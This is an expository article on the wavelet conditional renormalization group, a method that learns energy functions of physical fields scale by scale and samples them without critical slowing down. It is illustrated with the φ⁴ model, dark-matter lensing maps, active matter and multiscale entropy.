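# The wavelet conditional renormalization group of Marchand, Ozawa, Biroli and Mallat

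## Background: energies, coarse-graining and wavelets

The wavelet conditional renormalization group (WCRG) is a method for learning the probability distribution of a physical field from examples and generating new fields from it. A field here is a grid of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the magnetization at each site of a material. Tanguy Marchand, Misaki Ozawa, Giulio Biroli and Stéphane Mallat posted the method in July 2022, spelling it WC-RG, and published it in *Physical Review X* in 2023 as *Multiscale Data-Driven Energy Estimation and Generation*. They wanted to recover an unknown energy function, the formula that determines how probable each field is, from sample fields alone. They also wanted to generate new samples quickly, including from systems where distant sites vary together and standard sampling becomes very slow.

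The four researchers brought together wavelet mathematics and statistical physics. Mallat, a mathematician, invented the fast wavelet transform, an algorithm that splits an image into layers of detail at successive resolutions. It became central to the JPEG 2000 compression standard, according to CNRS News' *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (2025). Biroli and Ozawa brought the renormalization group, a procedure from statistical physics for working out how a system's energy function changes as the system is viewed more coarsely. Marchand had already worked with Mallat on wavelet statistics for cosmological maps.

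### Fields and energies

Write φ₀ for a field at its finest resolution. In a system at thermal equilibrium its probability has the Boltzmann–Gibbs form

p(φ₀) = e^(−E(φ₀)) / Z,

where E is the energy function and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Low-energy fields are likely and high-energy fields are rare. If one field's energy is lower than another's by 1, it is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, whatever the value of Z. That last part is convenient, because Z is a sum over every possible field and for most models nobody can compute it.

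The formula also makes sense away from equilibrium. Brossollet, Lempereur and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Energy, Interactions and Out of Equilibrium nature of Scalar Active Matter*, define an effective energy as minus the logarithm of a system's steady-state distribution. Out of equilibrium, the forces that drive the system no longer derive from E as they do at equilibrium, and short-range forces can produce an effective energy with long-range interactions. So for many real systems a physicist can know the equations of motion without knowing the form of E. Learning it from samples is then attractive.

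*Hierarchic Flows to Estimate and Sample High-dimensional Probabilities* (2024) uses "learning" in exactly this sense: approximating the energy function, and optimizing the approximation, from measured or simulated fields. In practice one picks a form for E, usually a weighted sum of simple terms,

E = θ₁U₁ + θ₂U₂ + …,

and fits the weights. Each U is some easily computed function of the field, for instance the sum of the products of neighbouring values. The weights θ are the coupling parameters.

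The φ⁴ model (say "phi-four") is the standard testing ground, a simple lattice model of a magnet. In the version that Marchand and his co-authors use, its energy is

E₀(φ₀) = (β/2) Σ (φ₀(i) − φ₀(i′))² + Σ [φ₀(i)⁴ − (1 + 2β) φ₀(i)²].

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring sites i and i′, and it raises the energy wherever neighbours differ. The second runs over single sites. Plotted against the value at one site, it is a W-shaped "double well" with two equally low minima, one at a positive value and one at a negative value. On a two-dimensional grid, multiplying out the squares in the first sum cancels the 2β in the coefficient 1 + 2β. This leaves a fixed double well, φ⁴ − φ², at each site, minus β times the product of each pair of neighbouring values. So β sets how strongly the energy favours neighbours with the same sign, and it acts as an inverse temperature.

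When β is small, patches of positive and negative sites appear and disappear at random, and the average magnetization is near zero. When β is large, most of the grid settles into one of the two wells. A phase transition separates these regimes at β of about 0.67 in two dimensions. At the transition, the correlation between two sites falls off only as a power of the distance between them, and patches of every size, up to the size of the grid, appear together.

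### Why learning an energy is hard

The first difficulty is the number of possible fields. Even if each site can take only ten values, a grid of 32 × 32 sites has 10^1024 possible fields. The number of examples needed to estimate an arbitrary distribution over them grows exponentially with the number of sites, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. In his slides on the method, *Renormalisation Group and Machine Learning*, Biroli reports fitting about 250 parameters to between 10,000 and 70,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels. This can work only if the distribution has structure to exploit. Physical fields tend to have such structure, since the same rule usually holds at every site, and in a model like φ⁴ each site interacts directly only with its neighbours.

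This kind of structure reduces how much must be learned, but it doesn't address the second difficulty, which is the time sampling takes. Since Z is intractable, physicists sample from an energy function by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The usual method, the Metropolis algorithm, picks a site and proposes a small random change there. It always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE). The algorithm uses only energy differences, so it doesn't need Z. After enough sweeps over the grid, the field is almost independent of its starting state and counts as a new sample.

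How many sweeps is enough? Away from a phase transition the number τ stays modest, however large the grid. At the transition it grows with the side L of the grid as

τ ~ L^z,

with z about 2 for local updates in two dimensions. This is critical slowing down. The reason is that one-site changes have to break up correlated patches as wide as the grid, and they can only nibble at them. (A random walker also needs about L² steps to cover a distance L.) Doubling the side of the grid quadruples the number of sweeps, and each sweep now visits four times as many sites, so an independent sample costs sixteen times as much computation.

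Physicists have found ways around this for particular models. Cluster algorithms, which flip whole connected patches in one move, reduce z to roughly 0.2–0.3, but they apply only to the Ising model, in which each site is up or down, and its close relatives. Multigrid Monte Carlo, which Jonathan Goodman and Alan Sokal proposed in 1989, makes changes at coarse scales as well as fine ones. It removes the slowdown entirely when the energy is purely quadratic, but z stays at about 2 for the φ⁴ model. Making changes at several scales is evidently not enough, because the probability distribution that governs the changes at each scale also matters.

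The slowdown also makes it harder to learn an energy. The standard fitting procedure draws samples from the current model, compares their average U's with those of the data, adjusts the couplings slightly and repeats. Each adjustment needs its own MCMC run, so near the transition every step is very slow. The procedure also needs a great many steps there, because a tiny change in a coupling drastically alters the large-scale correlations, so the adjustments must be tiny.

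### The renormalization group

Physicists developed the renormalization group (RG) to deal with the difficulty of phase transitions, long before anyone tried to learn energies from data. Leo Kadanoff's version replaces each small block of sites with its average. Kenneth Wilson's version removes the shortest wavelengths first, then the next shortest, and so on. Both start from a known microscopic energy E₀.

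Call the field after j rounds of coarse-graining φⱼ. Each round doubles the length scale, so φⱼ lives at scale 2ʲ. Call the detail that the j-th round removes φ̄ⱼ. Physicists know this detail as the fast degrees of freedom, since short-range fluctuations relax quickly. One RG step adds up the probabilities of all the fine fields that share the same coarse field:

Eⱼ(φⱼ) = −log ∫ e^(−Eⱼ₋₁(φⱼ₋₁)) dφ̄ⱼ + constant.

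A case with only two sites shows what the integral does. Let the sites have values x and y, and describe them instead by a coarse value s = (x + y)/√2 and a detail d = (x − y)/√2. The squared difference between neighbours involves d alone, since (x − y)² = 2d². The quadratic part of the well also splits cleanly, into s² + d². The fourth powers do not:

x⁴ + y⁴ = ½s⁴ + 3s²d² + ½d⁴.

The middle term couples the coarse value s to the detail d. If d fluctuates with variance σ², integrating over it adds roughly 3σ²s² to the energy of s. In the φ⁴ model the s² term starts out negative, which creates the double well, so fluctuations in d make the double well in s shallower, or remove it if they are strong enough.

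On a full grid this effect competes with the coupling between neighbouring blocks, and β determines which dominates. Below the transition, repeated steps remove the double well until the coarse field is nearly Gaussian, with a single well at zero. Above it, the coarse field settles on one side or the other. Exactly at the transition, if one also rescales the field after each step, the coupling parameters settle at values that further steps leave unchanged. The energy function is then at a fixed point of coarse-graining, which explains why critical fields look alike at every magnification. Biroli describes the procedure as a flow in the space of energy functions, with second-order phase transitions at its non-trivial fixed points.

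The integral can rarely be computed exactly. Even the two-site example produces terms in s⁶, s⁸ and higher powers that the original form of E did not contain, and physicists have to truncate them or project them back onto a manageable set of terms. These approximations remain controlled at the critical point because each step integrates only over the fast detail, which has no long-range correlations of its own.

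When we have data instead of a theory, the usual starting point, E₀, is unknown and is what we want to estimate. WCRG therefore runs in the opposite direction, from coarse to fine, and learns from the examples how probable each layer of detail is given the coarser field. This requires an exactly invertible way to split a field into a coarse part and detail.

### One step of a wavelet transform

Averaging the row of numbers 7, 5, 2, 6 in pairs gives 6 and 4. Half the difference within each pair, first minus second, is 1 for the first pair and −2 for the second. The averages are a coarser version of the row, and the half-differences are the detail. Adding and subtracting them recovers the original numbers: 6 + 1 = 7, 6 − 1 = 5, 4 − 2 = 2, 4 + 2 = 6. Repeating the step on the averages 6 and 4 gives an overall average of 5 and one more detail, 1. The row has become four new numbers, 5, 1, 1,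 −2, ordered from coarse to fine.

This is the Haar wavelet transform, up to a constant. The usual convention divides the sums and differences by √2 instead of 2, as in the two-site example above, so that the step preserves the sum of the squares (here 114). Mathematicians call such a change of coordinates orthogonal. Mallat's fast algorithm works the same way with more general weights. It slides a smoothing filter and a differencing filter along the field, keeps every second result from each, and repeats the step on the smoothed half.

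In two dimensions, one filters along the rows and then along the columns. Smoothing in both directions gives the coarse field. The other three combinations each give details in a different orientation, and together they form the wavelet field φ̄ⱼ. A 32 × 32 image becomes a 16 × 16 coarse image and three 16 × 16 detail images, which still total 1,024 numbers. After five such steps, the coarse field is a single number. CNRS News reports that Mallat sees wavelets in the opposite direction, from coarse to fine, as the details that progressively increase an image's resolution.

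### Which wavelet

Marchand and his co-authors point out that Kadanoff's block averages are the coarse half of a Haar transform, and that Wilson's 1971 calculation amounts to using another wavelet, now called the Shannon wavelet. In this respect, two founding versions of the renormalization group differ by a choice of filter, and each filter has a weakness that the other lacks.

The weaknesses arise because an energy like that of φ⁴ has two kinds of term. The neighbour term is simplest when the field is written as a sum of waves of different lengths, because each wave then contributes separately. The φ⁴ term is simplest site by site, and when written in waves it couples every wavelength to every other. Good coordinates have to handle both terms at once, so each wavelet should occupy a small region of space and a narrow band of wavelengths.

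A Haar wavelet is a step, +1 on one half of a short interval and −1 on the other. It is as compact in space as a wavelet can be, but its sharp jumps spread it over a wide range of wavelengths, so it represents the neighbour term poorly. As a result, Kadanoff's scheme cannot describe the fixed point of a purely quadratic energy. It therefore gives wrong answers in high dimensions and misses the upper critical dimension, above which critical behaviour becomes simple. The Shannon wavelet covers only one band of wavelengths, but its tails decay slowly in space, so the φ⁴ term links coefficients that lie far apart.

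Marchand and his co-authors use a wavelet from the family that Ingrid Daubechies constructed, which sits between these extremes. Members of the family differ in their number q of vanishing moments. A wavelet with q vanishing moments gives exactly zero on any polynomial of degree below q, so smooth trends don't appear in the detail. Haar is the case q = 1, and Shannon corresponds to infinite q. A larger q gives a cleaner band of wavelengths but a wider wavelet, and Daubechies's filters keep the width to the minimum, 2q − 1. The paper uses q = 4, so the smoothing filter blends eight values along each row or column where Haar blends two. In these coordinates both parts of the φ⁴ energy become nearly diagonal, meaning that each wavelet coefficient interacts mainly with others close to it in position and in scale. The smoothness needed depends on the data, and Brossollet and colleagues note that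 WCRG allows the user to choose a wavelet that suits the regularity of the field.

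## How the method learns and samples a field scale by scale

### The factorization

A wavelet step turns the field φⱼ₋₁ into the pair (φⱼ, φ̄ⱼ) and loses nothing, so a probability for the pair is also a probability for the field. By the product rule, the probability of the pair is the probability of the coarse field times the probability of the detail given that coarse field:

pⱼ₋₁(φⱼ₋₁) = αⱼ p̄ⱼ(φ̄ⱼ|φⱼ) pⱼ(φⱼ).

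The constant αⱼ is there because WCRG also rescales the numbers at each scale, which stretches or squeezes the probability density. The factor pⱼ(φⱼ) splits in the same way, and so does pⱼ₊₁(φⱼ₊₁), up to the coarsest scale 2ᴶ. Substituting each equation into the one before it gives

p₀(φ₀) = α p_J(φ_J) ∏ p̄ⱼ(φ̄ⱼ|φⱼ), with j running from 1 to J,

where α is the product of all the αⱼ.

For a 32 × 32 field, the finest layer of detail has 768 values and the coarser layers have 192, 48, 12 and 3. With the one remaining coarse value, these add up to 1,024.

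The factorization is exact for any distribution and any orthogonal wavelet. Guth, Lempereur and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Strongly Log-Concave Generative Models*, present it as a generalization of the autoregressive formula, which writes an image's probability as a product of the probabilities of each pixel given the pixels before it. Taking logarithms turns the product over scales into a sum. *Multiscale Entropies as Order Parameters for Nonequilibrium Phase Transitions* (Jung and Ozawa, 2026) uses this sum to split a system's entropy scale by scale.

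The only approximation comes from choosing a formula for each factor. WCRG is based on the assumption that a simple formula can approximate the factors p̄ⱼ more accurately than p₀ itself.

### A model for each layer of detail

Each conditional probability gets a Boltzmann form of its own:

p̄ⱼ(φ̄ⱼ|φⱼ) = exp[−Ēⱼ(φⱼ₋₁) + F̄ⱼ(φⱼ)] / Z̄ⱼ.

Here Ēⱼ is the energy of the detail given the coarse field. It is a function of φⱼ₋₁ because φⱼ₋₁ contains both. The free energy F̄ⱼ makes the probabilities of the detail sum to one for each coarse field. It is about as hard to compute as Z, but the method needs it only to recover the microscopic energy E₀, not to learn the couplings or to sample.

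The energy model that Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues (2022) use in *Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group* is

Ēⱼ = ½ φ̄ⱼᵀ K̄ⱼ,ⱼ φ̄ⱼ + ½ φ̄ⱼᵀ K̄ⱼ,ⱼ₊₁ φ̄ⱼ₊₁ + Σᵢ [vⱼ(φⱼ₋₁(i)) − vⱼ(Pφⱼ₋₁(i))].

The matrix K̄ⱼ,ⱼ couples details within a layer, and K̄ⱼ,ⱼ₊₁ couples them to details in the next coarser layer. (At the coarsest scale, φ̄ⱼ₊₁ stands for φ_J.) Both matrices depend only on relative position, so the same weights apply everywhere on the grid. The model omits couplings to still coarser layers, which are negligible if the wavelet covers a narrow enough band of wavelengths.

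With the quadratic terms alone, the detail would be Gaussian. The non-Gaussian part comes from the local potential vⱼ, a single function applied to the value at every site. Pφⱼ₋₁ is the field obtained by inverting the wavelet step with the detail set to zero, so the subtraction removes the terms that depend only on the coarse field. In the earlier two-site example, with coarse value s and detail d, the subtraction reduces x⁴ + y⁴ to 3s²d² + ½d⁴. The term 3s²d² penalizes detail more heavily where the coarse field is strong, and no quadratic coupling can express this dependence between scales.

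Physicists usually write such potentials as polynomials, but high powers grow so fast that they can make the computation unstable. Marchand and colleagues instead add up "hat" functions, triangles of the form

h(x) = max(x + a, 0) − 2 max(x, 0) + max(x − a, 0).

Each triangle has a base of width 2a, and its neighbours are centred a distance a to either side. A weighted sum of the triangles can produce any curve made of straight segments between these centres. For φ⁴, Marchand et al. use 17 triangles in the disordered phase and at the transition, and 36 in the magnetized phase. The curve is not meant to match the true potential at extreme field values, which the examples almost never reach.

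### Learning the couplings

The φ⁴ experiments start from 10,000 example fields at each value of β. Applying the wavelet transform to every example gives 10,000 pairs of coarse field and detail at each scale. A scale factor γⱼ, computed from these pairs, then normalizes the detail so that the variances of its three orientations add up to 1. Much of the method's speed depends on this normalization.

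At the coarsest scale of a 32 × 32 field, each example has shrunk to one number, and learning p_J means fitting a curve to a histogram. For every other layer, collect the weights in K̄ and vⱼ into a list θ̄ⱼ and the terms they multiply into a list Ūⱼ, so that Ēⱼ = θ̄ⱼ·Ūⱼ. Learning then follows the standard fitting cycle, except that the coarse field φⱼ comes from an example and stays fixed while Metropolis updates the detail φ̄ⱼ. Each cycle rebuilds φⱼ₋₁ from the result, averages Ūⱼ over many such fields and adjusts the couplings:

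θ̄ⱼ ← θ̄ⱼ + ε (⟨Ūⱼ⟩ in the model − ⟨Ūⱼ⟩ in the data).

If a term is larger on average in the model's fields than in the data, the update raises its coupling, which makes fields with a large value of that term less likely. The updates stop when the averages agree. This is gradient descent with step size ε on the negative log-likelihood, which is convex in the couplings, so the descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

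Each layer can be learned separately because the coarse fields come from the data rather than from the model. An error in the couplings at one scale therefore doesn't spoil the training at another. The layers could be learned in any order, but going from coarse to fine lets the learned couplings of one layer serve as a good starting guess for the next. This guess should be close at a phase transition, where the field looks similar at every scale.

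### Generating a field

Sampling follows the factorization from its coarsest factor to its finest:

1. Draw the coarsest value φ_J from p_J.
2. Holding φⱼ fixed, run Metropolis on φ̄ⱼ with the learned energy Ēⱼ until the detail has forgotten its starting state.
3. Invert the wavelet step to combine φⱼ and φ̄ⱼ into the finer field φⱼ₋₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at the next finer scale until φ₀ is complete.

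The free energy F̄ⱼ cancels in step 2, because the coarse field doesn't change.

In two dimensions, the layers of detail contain L² − 1 values in total, so one sweep through every layer takes about as much computation as one sweep over the original grid. If a fixed number of sweeps per layer is enough, the computation needed to generate a new field grows as L². This is the best possible scaling, since any algorithm must output L² values. Direct sampling at the transition needs about L⁴ updates.

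The procedure never corrects a coarse value after adding finer detail. No correction is needed because the coarse distribution pⱼ already averages over all the values the finer detail could take. Multigrid Monte Carlo lacks this averaging because, as Marchand and colleagues point out, it projects the microscopic energy directly onto the coarse fields instead of using the conditional distribution at each scale.

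### Why the detail is quick to sample

All of this depends on the fixed number of sweeps. For example, suppose two sites have Gaussian values x and y, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The normalized sum (x + y)/√2 has variance 1.9, and the normalized difference (x − y)/√2 has variance 0.1, so a scatter plot of x against y is a long, thin ellipse. A sampler that moves in small steps has to keep them short enough for the narrow direction, so it needs many steps to travel the long one. The ratio of the variances, 19, measures how bad the problem is. Dividing the sum by √1.9 and the difference by √0.1 gives both variance 1, which turns the ellipse into a circle and reduces the ratio to 1.

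On a critical grid, the ellipse is much thinner. The variance of a wave with wavenumber k (2π divided by its wavelength) grows as |k|^(−ζ) for long waves, with ζ equal to 2 or a little less. For L = 32 and ζ = 2, the longest wave along an axis has about 256 times the variance of the shortest. Doubling L raises this ratio to about 1,024.

Theorem IV.1 of Marchand and colleagues shows that wavelets and rescaling remove this imbalance within every layer of detail. Let φ be a statistically uniform field in continuous d-dimensional space, whose covariance has eigenvalues

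λ(k) = c |k|^(−ζ).

If the wavelet has at least ζ/2 vanishing moments, there are two positive constants A and B such that the eigenvalues λ̄ⱼ(k) of the covariance of the normalized detail φ̄ⱼ satisfy

A ≤ λ̄ⱼ(k) ≤ B

for every scale j and every k in [−π, π]ᵈ. In words, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest has a ceiling, B/A, that doesn't rise with the size of the system.

The proof works because a wavelet responds mainly to waves within about one octave, a factor of two in wavelength. Across one octave the power law changes by a factor of only 2^ζ, or about 4. Very long waves can still leak through, and their variance diverges as |k|^(−ζ) when k goes to zero. A wavelet with q vanishing moments lets through a share of that variance proportional to |k|^(2q), so the leaked variance scales as |k|^(2q−ζ), which stays finite when q is at least ζ/2. The normalization γⱼ removes the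 remaining overall growth in variance from one scale to the next.

This condition is mild. When ζ is at most 2, it requires only one vanishing moment, which even the Haar wavelet has. The experiments use a Daubechies wavelet with four vanishing moments because this makes it safer to leave out couplings between distant scales.

### The timing tests

Marchand and colleagues measured sampling times in the φ⁴ model after the couplings had converged. For direct Metropolis sampling, they counted how many sweeps the magnetization's autocorrelation took to fall to 1/e. This time grew as L^2.04 at the transition. For wavelet sampling, they tracked the average size of the finest details, and the time stayed nearly constant as L grew and as β approached the transition. Bandini, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming critical slowing down in frustrated spin systems by learned multiscale sampling*,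 found the same nearly constant time in a magnet with competing interactions.

The φ⁴ test has to measure its two relaxation times on different quantities, because wavelet details average to zero over the grid and so the magnetization can't change while the coarse field is fixed. The test shows that the typical size of the details settles quickly, but it can't rule out some other pattern in them that changes more slowly.

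Conditional learning was also faster. The largest step ε that still led to an accurate energy was 0.5, a hundred times larger than the 0.005 for direct learning at the φ⁴ transition.

The Gaussian model gives a cleaner measurement of learning time because its averages can be computed exactly by inverting a matrix, without MCMC noise. Marchand and colleagues counted the descent steps needed to reduce the relative error in the energy to about 3 per cent. With direct learning, the number of steps grew as ξ⁴, where ξ is the correlation length, the distance over which sites vary together. This is because the variance of the longest waves grows as ξ², and the terms in the energy are products of two field values, so their variance grows as ξ⁴. The largest safe step shrinks in proportion. Conditional learning took nearly the same number of steps at every ξ, on grids up to 64 × 64. Its error levelled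 off at a small value above zero because the model omits couplings beyond neighbouring scales.

These times do not include the time needed to obtain the training examples. For φ⁴, the training fields came from direct MCMC, which is subject to the slowdown that WCRG avoids. WCRG's time savings are clearest when the examples come from an experiment or an existing simulation, or when one wants many more fields than the training set contains.

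### How much of this is proved

Theorem IV.1 concerns covariances. A Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its mean and covariance, so for Gaussian fields the theorem, together with related results on wavelets, establishes that sampling and learning both avoid critical slowing down.

For φ⁴ the argument is qualitative. The speed of learning depends on the covariances of the terms in Ūⱼ, computed conditional on the coarse field and then averaged over coarse fields. Marchand and colleagues expect these covariances to be short-ranged because the details have short-range correlations and each term in Ūⱼ is local. A proof would have to control the non-linear potential and show that conditioning on the coarse field does not create long-range correlations.

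Fast sampling is even harder to guarantee. Local MCMC is guaranteed to be fast only if every kind of correlation among the details, not just the covariance, is short-ranged given a typical coarse field. Physicists have good reason to believe that this holds, because well-tested renormalization-group calculations of how critical systems relax depend on the short-scale variables settling quickly. Those calculations aren't rigorous, though, and Marchand and colleagues call a full proof "an open mathematical challenge".

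### A partial guarantee

In 2023, Guth and colleagues addressed part of this challenge with a different property, which concerns the shape of the energy. A distribution is strongly log-concave if its energy curves upward in every direction, with curvature between two positive constants m and M. Such an energy has a single valley, which samplers provably explore quickly. The φ⁴ energy lacks this property because it has a double well. A conditionally strongly log-concave model needs it only for the detail in each layer once the coarse field is fixed, whatever that field is. With two φ⁴ sites, for example, the probability has peaks where the values are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their sum therefore has two peaks, but once the sum is fixed, their difference can have just one.

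Whether a φ⁴ layer qualifies depends on two curvatures. At the hump between its wells, the local potential curves downward by 2 + 4β. The neighbour term curves upward, most strongly for the shortest waves, where its curvature reaches 8β on a two-dimensional grid. For those waves, the upward curvature is larger if β is greater than ½, which includes the transition. The margin is small. At β = 0.68 the upward curvature is 5.44 and the downward curvature is 4.72, so this worst-case calculation covers only a thin band of the shortest waves. An ordinary wavelet layer spans a whole octave and may not qualify. Guth and colleagues therefore used wavelet packets, which divide each octave into narrower bands. When they computed the curvatures for critical φ⁴ fields, the smallest ones rose above zero as the bands narrowed.

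For layers that qualify, they replaced Metropolis with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which moves all the details at once and tilts each proposal towards lower energy. The number of steps it needs grows at most as √n × M/m, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of details in the layer. Since √n is proportional to L, sampling could still slow somewhat as the system grows. In their φ⁴ test, the time grew as the number of pixels to the power 0.35, compared with 1.0 for direct MALA. A power near one third is typical of MALA even when the variables are independent, so the remaining growth probably comes from the sampler rather than from critical correlations.

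The same property makes learning faster. Guth and colleagues fit the couplings by score matching, which compares the slopes of the log-probability instead of averages over simulated fields. It needs no MCMC, and when the energy is a weighted sum of fixed terms, the best weights can be found by solving one set of linear equations. Learning a model of 64 × 64 fields took seconds on a graphics processor, where the earlier procedure took hours on an ordinary processor. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, although the earlier procedure is hard to run in parallel because each MCMC step depends on the one before.

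The learning guarantee requires the best model in the chosen family to be conditionally strongly log-concave and to fit the slopes well. The terms in its energy must be distinct enough for the linear equations to have a stable solution, and must satisfy some technical conditions on their size and smoothness. There must also be more examples than parameters. A further result bounds the error in the finished field by the sum of the learning and sampling errors over all scales, so a small error at each scale can't grow out of control as the method moves to finer ones.

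These theorems don't quite cover the φ⁴ model, because they require the curvature to stay below a bound M, and the curvature of φ⁴ grows without limit at large field values. The curvature calculation also covers only the first layer of detail. To extend it to coarser layers, Guth and colleagues rely on the field's energy having the same form at every scale. At the transition, this is a well-supported result of renormalization-group physics, but they don't prove it.

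## What the method recovers, and how accurately

### Rebuilding the energy

WCRG learns a separate energy Ēⱼ for each layer of detail, but physicists usually want a single energy E₀ for the original field. The factorization provides one. Taking minus the logarithm of pⱼ₋₁ = αⱼ p̄ⱼ pⱼ gives, up to a constant,

Eⱼ₋₁ = Eⱼ + Ēⱼ − F̄ⱼ.

Applying this at every scale gives

E₀ = E_J + Σ (Ēⱼ − F̄ⱼ), with j running from 1 to J.

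The free energy here is F̄ⱼ(φⱼ) = −log ∫ e^(−Ēⱼ) dφ̄ⱼ, again up to a constant. The earlier example of two sites with coarse value s and detail d shows why it must be subtracted. If the energy of d given s is (a + 3s²)d² for some positive a, the integral over d is √(π/(a + 3s²)), so the free energy is ½ log(a + 3s²) plus a constant. When s is large, d fluctuates less, which makes that s less probable. The coarse energy, learned from coarse values alone, already includes this penalty, so E₀ would include it twice without the subtraction.

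Sampling can skip this step because F̄ⱼ is constant while the coarse field is fixed. Computing E₀ requires F̄ⱼ as a function, because E₀ must be comparable across fields with different coarse parts.

On a real grid the integral is intractable, and Marchand and colleagues estimate it by thermodynamic integration, a standard technique for computing free energies. They multiply the non-linear part of Ēⱼ by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the detail is Gaussian and its free energy has an exact formula. As λ increases, the free energy changes at a rate equal to the average of the non-linear part, so

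F̄ⱼ = F̄ⱼ(λ = 0) + ∫₀¹ ⟨non-linear part⟩_λ dλ.

About ten values of λ are enough. At each one, MCMC estimates the average by sampling the detail with the coarse field held fixed, which avoids critical slowing down.

This yields one number for each coarse field in the training set. A regression then fits those numbers with a formula, again a quadratic term plus a local potential, and the rebuilt energy becomes

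E₀(φ₀) = ½ φ₀ᵀK₀φ₀ + Σ Vⱼ(φⱼ), with j running from 0 to J.

K₀ couples pairs of sites, and Vⱼ sums a potential over the sites of φⱼ. Each site of φ₃ summarizes a region at least eight sites wide, so a coarse-scale potential is a long-range interaction between the original sites.

### The φ⁴ test

The φ⁴ model has a known energy, so the estimated energy can be checked against it. Marchand and colleagues did this on 32 × 32 grids at four values of β (0.5 and 0.6 in the disordered phase, 0.67 at the transition and 0.76 in the magnetized phase). The generated fields looked like the originals, and at the transition the histograms of site values for the generated and original fields agreed closely, as did the energies. The estimated potential nearly coincided with the true double well, and K₀ with the discrete Laplacian, the matrix that describes the neighbour term.

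The potentials learned at successive scales also show the renormalization group running in reverse. At β = 0.5 the potential has a single well at coarse scales and gradually develops a second at finer scales. At the transition the double well keeps its shape over many scales, as one expects near a fixed point. At β = 0.76 every training field had positive magnetization, yet the finest potential was symmetric, so the method recovered a symmetry of the energy that the data didn't display.

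Because φ⁴ has a single local potential, Marchand and colleagues required the potentials at intermediate and coarse scales to cancel before they fitted the free energies. This made the test easier in one respect, because they assumed that the energy is local rather than inferring it from the regression. The regression supported that assumption, with a mean-square error of about 10⁻⁵ of the mean-square free energy at every β, or a typical error of about 0.3 per cent.

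### Dark-matter maps

Marchand and colleagues also applied the method to a system with no known energy: weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the mass in front of them. They used maps simulated by the Columbia Lensing group, similar to those the Euclid space telescope would produce. They reduced the resolution, capped the highest peaks and cut out 78,126 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, though about 3,000 would have given nearly the same results.

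These maps have rare, very bright spots where dark matter is concentrated, so the histogram of pixel values has a long tail, which the generated maps reproduced. The histogram doesn't show how the pixels are arranged, so their arrangement was compared by eye.

In the rebuilt energy, K₀ was again close to a discrete Laplacian, which nobody had expected, but this time the potentials were non-zero at every scale. They favour high values at fine scales, and this effect weakens at coarse scales. Small bright spots can therefore form without growing into large bright regions. Marchand and colleagues compare this to the way gravity gathers matter into clumps.

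### An accurate energy that generates the wrong images

They then sampled the rebuilt lensing energy E₀ directly, using MCMC on the pixels instead of the wavelet details. In the resulting images, bright pixels wrongly formed winding clusters, which they liken to an ant colony, and the tail of the histogram was far too heavy. The same conditional couplings had generated good maps from coarse to fine, so the error had to come from the fitted free energies, which only E₀ uses.

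The clusters were two to three pixels wide, which suggested an error in V₁, the potential at the scale one step coarser than the pixels. Marchand and colleagues readjusted only V₁, by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. The curve barely changed, but the new images looked right and their histogram matched that of the data.

How can such a small correction matter so much? For an energy θ·U, changing the couplings by a small amount δθ changes the model's averages by

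δ⟨U⟩ ≈ −Cov(U) δθ,

where Cov(U) is the covariance matrix of the terms in the energy. When distant sites vary together, some of its eigenvalues are huge. They are the reason direct learning needs tiny steps, and they also turn small coupling errors into large errors in the fields. The covariances for a single layer of detail stay moderate, so small errors in the conditional couplings do little harm.

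E₀ is therefore useful for identifying the interactions in a system, but the coarse-to-fine procedure is the safer way to generate fields. The φ⁴ result needs the same caution, because two potentials that nearly coincide on a plot can still describe noticeably different fields, particularly at a phase transition.

### Effective energies out of equilibrium

Brossollet and colleagues used the rebuilt energy in the first of these ways to study Active Model B+, a field theory of self-propelled particles such as swimming microorganisms. Two parameters control the activity, which is the driving that keeps the system out of equilibrium. When both are zero, the system is passive and the model describes ordinary phase separation with a φ⁴ energy. In this case, WCRG recovered the expected discrete Laplacian for K₀.

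At low activity, large domains grow at the expense of small ones, as they do in equilibrium, and the effective energy has only short-range interactions. At strong activity, this growth reverses and the domains settle at a finite size. Brossollet and colleagues attribute the small domains to long-range interactions that then appear in the effective energy. The range of the interactions is related to the length scale at which the system visibly violates time-reversal symmetry. This relation supports interpreting the potentials physically, although no exact effective energy is available to check them against.

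A quadratic term and local potentials describe the structures in some fields poorly. In *Hierarchic Flows*, Etienne Lempereur and Mallat used richer energy terms called scattering covariances, which measure how activity at one scale varies with activity at another. These terms come from applying a second wavelet transform to the magnitudes of the first one's coefficients. Lempereur and Mallat used them to generate two-dimensional turbulent flows and images of dark-matter density.

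### Entropy, scale by scale

In September 2026 Jung and Ozawa used WCRG to measure entropy, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of fields a system typically visits. By the factorization, the total entropy is

S₀ = S_J + Σ S̄ⱼ,

where S_J is the entropy of the coarsest value and S̄ⱼ that of the detail φ̄ⱼ given φⱼ. They estimate each S̄ⱼ by averaging minus the log of the learned conditional probability over the example fields. This takes thermodynamic integration, but only the average of the free energy matters, so it avoids the regression that caused trouble with lensing.

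The estimate also tests the model. Apart from sampling noise, the average can't fall below the true entropy, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's distribution is from the true one. For φ⁴, Jung and Ozawa computed the true entropy separately by thermodynamic integration of the known energy. The two values agreed closely on grids from 4 × 4 to 128 × 128, for β between 0.3 and 0.86. This is stronger evidence than matching histograms, because the divergence takes the whole distribution into account. However, the comparison is per site, and an excess of 0.001 per site would be too small to see on a plot of entropy per site but would add up to about 16 over a 128 × 128 grid.

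The total entropy falls smoothly as β rises and shows little sign of the transition, but the entropies at coarse scales peak clearly there. The entropy at the coarsest scale, S_J, tracks half the logarithm of the magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetization fluctuates. This is expected because the coarsest field value is proportional to the magnetization, and the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance.

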